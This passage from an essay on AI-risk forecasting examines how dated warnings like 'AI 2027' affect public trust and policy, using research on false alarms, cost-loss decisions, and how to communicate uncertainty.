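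The people giving the warning have also changed. In 2025 the best-known warning came from a small nonprofit. By late 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies were asking for limits on their own work, which gives an official a better answer to Clarke's question about who else agrees. Officials may now be relying on those company heads rather than trusting the forecasters again. Critics also have a new objection, that large companies can benefit from rules smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Sacks had said in 2025 that the warnings were wrong. In 2026 he attacked the motives of the people giving them, calling Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He opposed the regulation both times, so his objections are weak evidence of how much a missed forecast affects an undecided official.

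People who changed sides would provide better evidence. The sponsors of the first two proposals are Democrats, whose party already favoured regulation more strongly. The single Republican behind the SAFE AI Act is more informative, and a public explanation from that member of what had changed since August 2025 would be more useful than a count of bills. If the posts of 2025 delayed a law by even six months, that could also be serious, because the forecasters think they have only a year or two.

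No government has yet paid heavily for a precaution taken because of the dates in *AI 2027*. If Congress passes one of the three proposals and 2027 ends without the events the scenario describes, supporters will have to explain the cost to voters and companies, as Califano's predecessors had to explain a vaccine for a disease that never came. Sacks could then repeat his August 2025 argument, this time about a date that had passed.

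## Ways of wording and correcting a dated warning

A warning can be worth giving even when the danger will probably not come. Weather researchers decide when to warn with the cost-loss rule:

act if p > C / L

Here p is the probability of the harm, C is the cost of a precaution and L is the loss the precaution would prevent. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's fable. Six villagers who run to the boy's aid each lose an hour's work worth $10, so C is $60. A wolf would kill about three sheep worth $200 each, so L is $600. The villagers should therefore come whenever p, the chance of a wolf, is above 60/600, or 10%.

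Suppose the boy hears rustling on 100 evenings and correctly puts the chance of a wolf at 20% each time. If he calls every time, the villagers spend $6,000 and find no wolf on about 80 evenings. If he never calls, about 20 wolves cost them $12,000. Listening to him therefore saves them half the money, even though most of his calls are false alarms.

The same arithmetic applies to AI. Alexander's description of *AI 2027* at its launch left about a 20% chance that events would move faster than in the story. At those odds, being prepared by 2027 is worthwhile if it costs less than a fifth of the loss it would prevent (L), even though the warning will look like a false alarm about four times in five. L includes only the harm that a policy would prevent, which makes it hard to estimate for AI. Villagers with sticks can drive off a wolf, but nobody knows how much a particular AI policy would reduce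 the danger.

Accepting many false alarms may also save money only over long periods, as Ardid and colleagues point out in their study of volcanoes. At Ruapehu in New Zealand, two minor eruptions in 14 years hurt nobody, and acting on the forecasts would have cost more over that period than doing nothing. They attribute this to good luck and still consider the precautions worthwhile, though taxpayers who had paid for ski slope closures over those years might disagree.

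### When people stop answering

The cost-loss rule assumes that everyone acts on a warning. Roulston and Smith drop this assumption and let q stand for the share of people who respond. The expected cost of giving a warning is then

qC + (1 − q)pL

In their model, q depends on how often warnings prove false in the long run. It doesn't fall by a fixed amount after each false alarm, though they note that recent ones might matter more in practice. In the simplest version, q equals the threshold for warning, so if the boy calls only when the chance of a wolf is at least 60%, then 60% of the villagers come. The model also treats every probability from 0 to 100% as equally common. With the fable's prices, it gives these results:

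| The boy calls when the chance of a wolf is above | Share of calls that are false alarms | Share of villagers who respond | Average cost per evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 100% (the original rule) | $57 |
| 10% | 45% | 10% | $276 |
| 59% | 21% | 59% | $199 |
| 90% | 5% | 90% | $254 |
| He never calls | None | None | $300 |

When false alarms put people off, the best probability threshold for issuing a warning rises from 10% to about 59%. Britain's Met Office used a threshold of 60% for early warnings of severe weather, which seems far too high under the ordinary rule. The threshold needs to change less when false alarms put people off only slightly. In that case, if a precaution costs 1% of the loss, the best threshold is about 30%, and using it can cut the average cost by more than half.

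But waiting for more certainty hardly helps when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms. In that case, Roulston and Smith found that raising the threshold saved less than 5%, because people respond only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters can rarely give. Warnings of an AI catastrophe probably fall into this category. A forecaster who waits to be 60% sure may never warn anyone, or may warn them too late.

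These thresholds depend on an assumed curve for how people respond, and Roulston and Smith admit that the real relationship is poorly understood. They advise publishing the probability and letting people make their own decisions. A farmer with a hundred sheep can then respond at 5%, while a neighbour with one old ram can wait for 50%.

People in experiments have mostly responded to probabilities more sensibly than the villagers in an online story called *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*. The villagers find no wolf, conclude that the boy's probabilities are wrong and call him an alarmist. The worry is that people who hear a real warning will also ignore the number.

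### Probabilities, flat advice and vague caveats

In LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting game, stating the probability of frost helped more than slightly reducing false alarms. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) compared giving people probabilities with telling them what to do. In its main experiment, 240 students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. Protection cost 25 tokens for half the students and 75 for the others, and the chance of a loss averaged 50%. Without a forecast, it was best to pay at 25 tokens and take the risk at 75. Some students saw the probability of a loss in each round, some saw only the advice "take the cost" or "take the risk", some saw both, and a control group saw neither.

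| Forecast | Followed it when it supported the usual choice | Followed it when it went against the usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Probability only | 78–81% | 88–94% |
| Advice only | 86–87% | 62–68% |
| Both | 83% | 82–91% |

(Each range covers the two prices of protection.)

Flat advice worked slightly better when it matched what students would have done anyway, but much worse when it meant changing course. Students also became less likely to follow advice to change course as false alarms built up. This cry-wolf effect was smaller but still present among students who saw probabilities. Warnings about AI are nearly always meant to make people change course, which is where flat statements are likely to be weakest.

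In a second experiment, with 118 students, Bolton and Katok also explained how they had calculated the advice. The explanation slightly weakened the cry-wolf effect but did not significantly increase how often students made the best choice. Showing the probability helped more. A long document on methods may therefore do less for a forecast's credibility than a probability stated next to the claim.

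Forecasters often fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. Participants read news-style texts about topics such as unemployment, migration and climate change. Some texts gave only a single figure, while others added a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed people, or a vague sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

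The range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in its source. The vague sentence reduced trust in the number by 0.55 and in the source by 0.21. Single words such as "estimated" did not reduce trust, but readers didn't seem to notice any uncertainty. In another test, on a live BBC News article with 1,531 readers, some read that unemployment was "between 3.7% and 4.1%". They recognized the uncertainty and trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

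Those figures described the present, and people may react differently to claims about the future. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of claim in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. Among 10,519 people in 12 countries, a range around a current COVID-19 statistic slightly lowered trust in the number but did not significantly affect trust in its source. In a further experiment, 2,309 people in Britain read an estimate of either current deaths or deaths in the coming week. The forecast was 591 a day, and some people also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. Adding a range did not significantly change trust for either period, while a vague caveat again reduced trust in the number.

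Studies of forecasts do not all agree. Kerr and colleagues describe another COVID-19 study in which people who saw a range for future deaths reported less trust in scientists than people who saw a single figure. Participants in that study were asked about scientists in general, while Kerr and colleagues asked about the people who had produced the number, which may explain part of the difference. Stating uncertainty did not increase trust in either of their own experiments. Participants in all these experiments answered before they could know whether a figure was right, so the results show how admitting uncertainty affects trust at first, but not whether it helps after a miss.

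### When a forecast changes

A forecaster who gets new information has to choose between updating a forecast and appearing consistent. On a Wednesday in October 2016, forecasters warned western Washington State that historic winds would arrive that Saturday. By late Friday an extreme storm had become less likely, but they didn't immediately tone down the public forecast. The storm shrank and stayed farther offshore, and critics across the country called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

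In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) report three experiments, with 683 students in total, on how changing a forecast and getting it wrong affect trust. The students saw one forecast on Monday and another on Tuesday for Wednesday's snow, and decided whether to close a school. The second forecast sometimes differed from the first, and half of the forecasts in the main trials proved wrong. Changing a forecast reduced trust by 0.24 to 0.61 standard deviations, while getting it wrong reduced trust by 0.69 to 0.79.

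On a six-point scale, students gave snowfall forecasts that changed and proved right average trust ratings of 3.21 to 3.29, compared with 2.96 to 3.11 for forecasts that stayed the same and proved wrong. The difference was clear in two experiments but could have been due to chance in the third. The students also relied mainly on the newer forecast when estimating how much snow would fall.

A later experiment partly contradicts this. In *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust* (2023), Burgeno and Joslyn gave 398 students 130 pairs of forecasts based on records of a real snowstorm. Larger changes between forecasts were associated with slightly higher trust. These changes ranged up to eight inches, compared with about two in the 2020 experiments. Students may have taken a large change as an honest sign of uncertainty, but the researchers had predicted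 the opposite result, so this explanation needs to be tested separately. Wrong forecasts reduced trust in both studies.

Half of the students in 2023 also saw the probability of at least six inches of snow. They trusted the forecasts a little more, with an average of 3.99 compared with 3.82, and errors reduced their trust slightly less. Adding a probability had made no difference in 2020, perhaps because six inches fell half the time whether the forecast had put the chance at 30% or 60%. Probabilities seem to help only if they are reliable, and people who forecast superintelligence have no long record to show that theirs are.

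### Practices for dated scenarios

There is a serious case for putting a single vivid date on an AI scenario. In its introduction, *AI 2027* calls claims about the future "often frustratingly vague" and argues that concrete predictions let people judge years later who was right. Someone who warns that AI "may soon become dangerous" can repeat the warning for thirty years without ever being wrong, so readers never learn whether to trust them. A date also gives a government a deadline for preparing.

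The dates inside a story already make it checkable, so putting a year in the title mainly adds publicity. It also makes the forecast less clear, because a title has no room for a probability and tends to stay the same when the forecast changes, as *AI 2027* did. A dated title resembles the flat advice in Bolton and Katok's game, though neither they nor the weather researchers tested titles. Menon and Zhang's experiment suggests that an early year may also cause less alarm than writers expect. But their participants had to read the text, so the experiment can't show how many people a dated title attracts.

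A writer could also name a deadline for preparation, such as "Ready by 2027". The cost-loss rule supports this, because a 20% chance that the event happens by a date can justify preparing by then, even if the event is more likely to come later. An engineer who builds a sea wall for a once-in-a-century flood isn't predicting that flood for next year. But a deadline makes a less exciting title than a prediction, and it is harder to refute, so the writer would still need to publish the forecast behind it.

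Giving a range beside the story has the best experimental support of these practices. It lowers trust only a little beforehand, and in the 2023 snow experiment, giving a probability slightly reduced the damage from errors. The main drawback is a loss of clarity, because ranges for AI are very wide. The 80% range for superintelligence in the supplements to *AI 2027* covered more than 70 years. Van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling a range made little difference to trust, but they tested nothing that wide. Some readers may reasonably conclude that they learn very little from such a forecast.

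Where the range appears matters too. A range in a supplement did little to stop reporters from measuring the delay from 2027. A plain sentence stating the range under the title from the first day might have done more than the note of November 2025. Headlines might still omit it, but readers who clicked through would see it at once.

Publishing several scenarios with different dates turns a range of possible dates into stories that people can imagine. A team could set one version in 2027, another in 2032 and another in 2045, each with its own reason for the pace, so that no single year would stand for the whole forecast. But few people will read three long scenarios, and journalists may cover only the earliest. Writers could also claim success for whichever version came closest. To prevent that, they should publish odds for each version and for "other", as the AI Futures Project did for Plan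 A and its rivals.

The main argument for writing several scenarios is that they help with planning, and one team doesn't have to write them all. *AI 2027* offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. One advantage of having different people write rival scenarios is that each writer stands to lose if the others are right. But a team still needs to give its own odds, because readers can't tell from the scenarios alone how likely anyone thinks each one is.

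Some evidence supports regular updates, but it is mixed and comes from snow forecasts. A fixed schedule, such as publishing dates every three months even when nothing has changed, could make a revision seem routine and harder to present as an admission of error. However, the AI Futures Project's frequent updates in 2026 didn't prevent headlines that presented revisions this way. Frequent updates also demand more attention from readers and can leave them unsure which forecast to judge, so each update should repeat the original forecast next to the new one and explain the change.

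Another problem with applying the snow experiments to AI is that people know from experience that Tuesday's forecast for Wednesday is usually better than Monday's, but they have no such experience with forecasts of superintelligence. The AI Futures Project moved its median dates later in 2025, then moved them earlier in 2026. A reader could see these changes as careful attention to evidence or as guesswork. The writers can encourage the first reading by stating in advance what would move their dates earlier or later, such as a change in how quickly AI learns to complete longer tasks.

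Forecasters who grade their own predictions publicly can explain a miss before somebody else does. Mackie (2023) advises in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond just as well to the next warning. This advice concerns a single false alarm, and Mackie treats repeated ones as a different problem. In the timetable experiment described earlier, however, people trusted an adviser less after a mistake even though someone had corrected it, so explaining an error may limit the loss of trust without undoing it.

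Self-grading also draws attention to failures that most readers would not have noticed, and readers may suspect the team of grading itself leniently. The team can reduce that suspicion by listing its worst misses first, keeping the original wording of its predictions and paying an outsider to check the grades. It also needs to write a summary for ordinary readers. Most people who saw a headline about the end of the world won't study a spreadsheet of pace multipliers, but they might read a paragraph on what the team got wrong and whether it changes the warning.

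Stating what would count as failure is the easiest of these practices, though the case for it rests on argument alone. For example, Kokotajlo and his co-authors could turn the deadline suggested earlier for *AI 2027* into a plain promise: "If no company has automated coding by October 2028, our forecast was wrong, and you should give our next one less weight." Critics would then know when to judge the forecast. The writers would also gain some protection against early verdicts, though probably not enough to have stopped Sacks, because anyone who said in 2025 that the forecast had failed would have to explain why the published deadline didn't apply.

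The statement also has to specify how a deliberate slowdown would void the forecast or move the deadline, which makes it longer and easier to misquote. And a team that expects automated coding in 2032, for example, should say how early it would have to arrive for the team to admit that its warning came too late.
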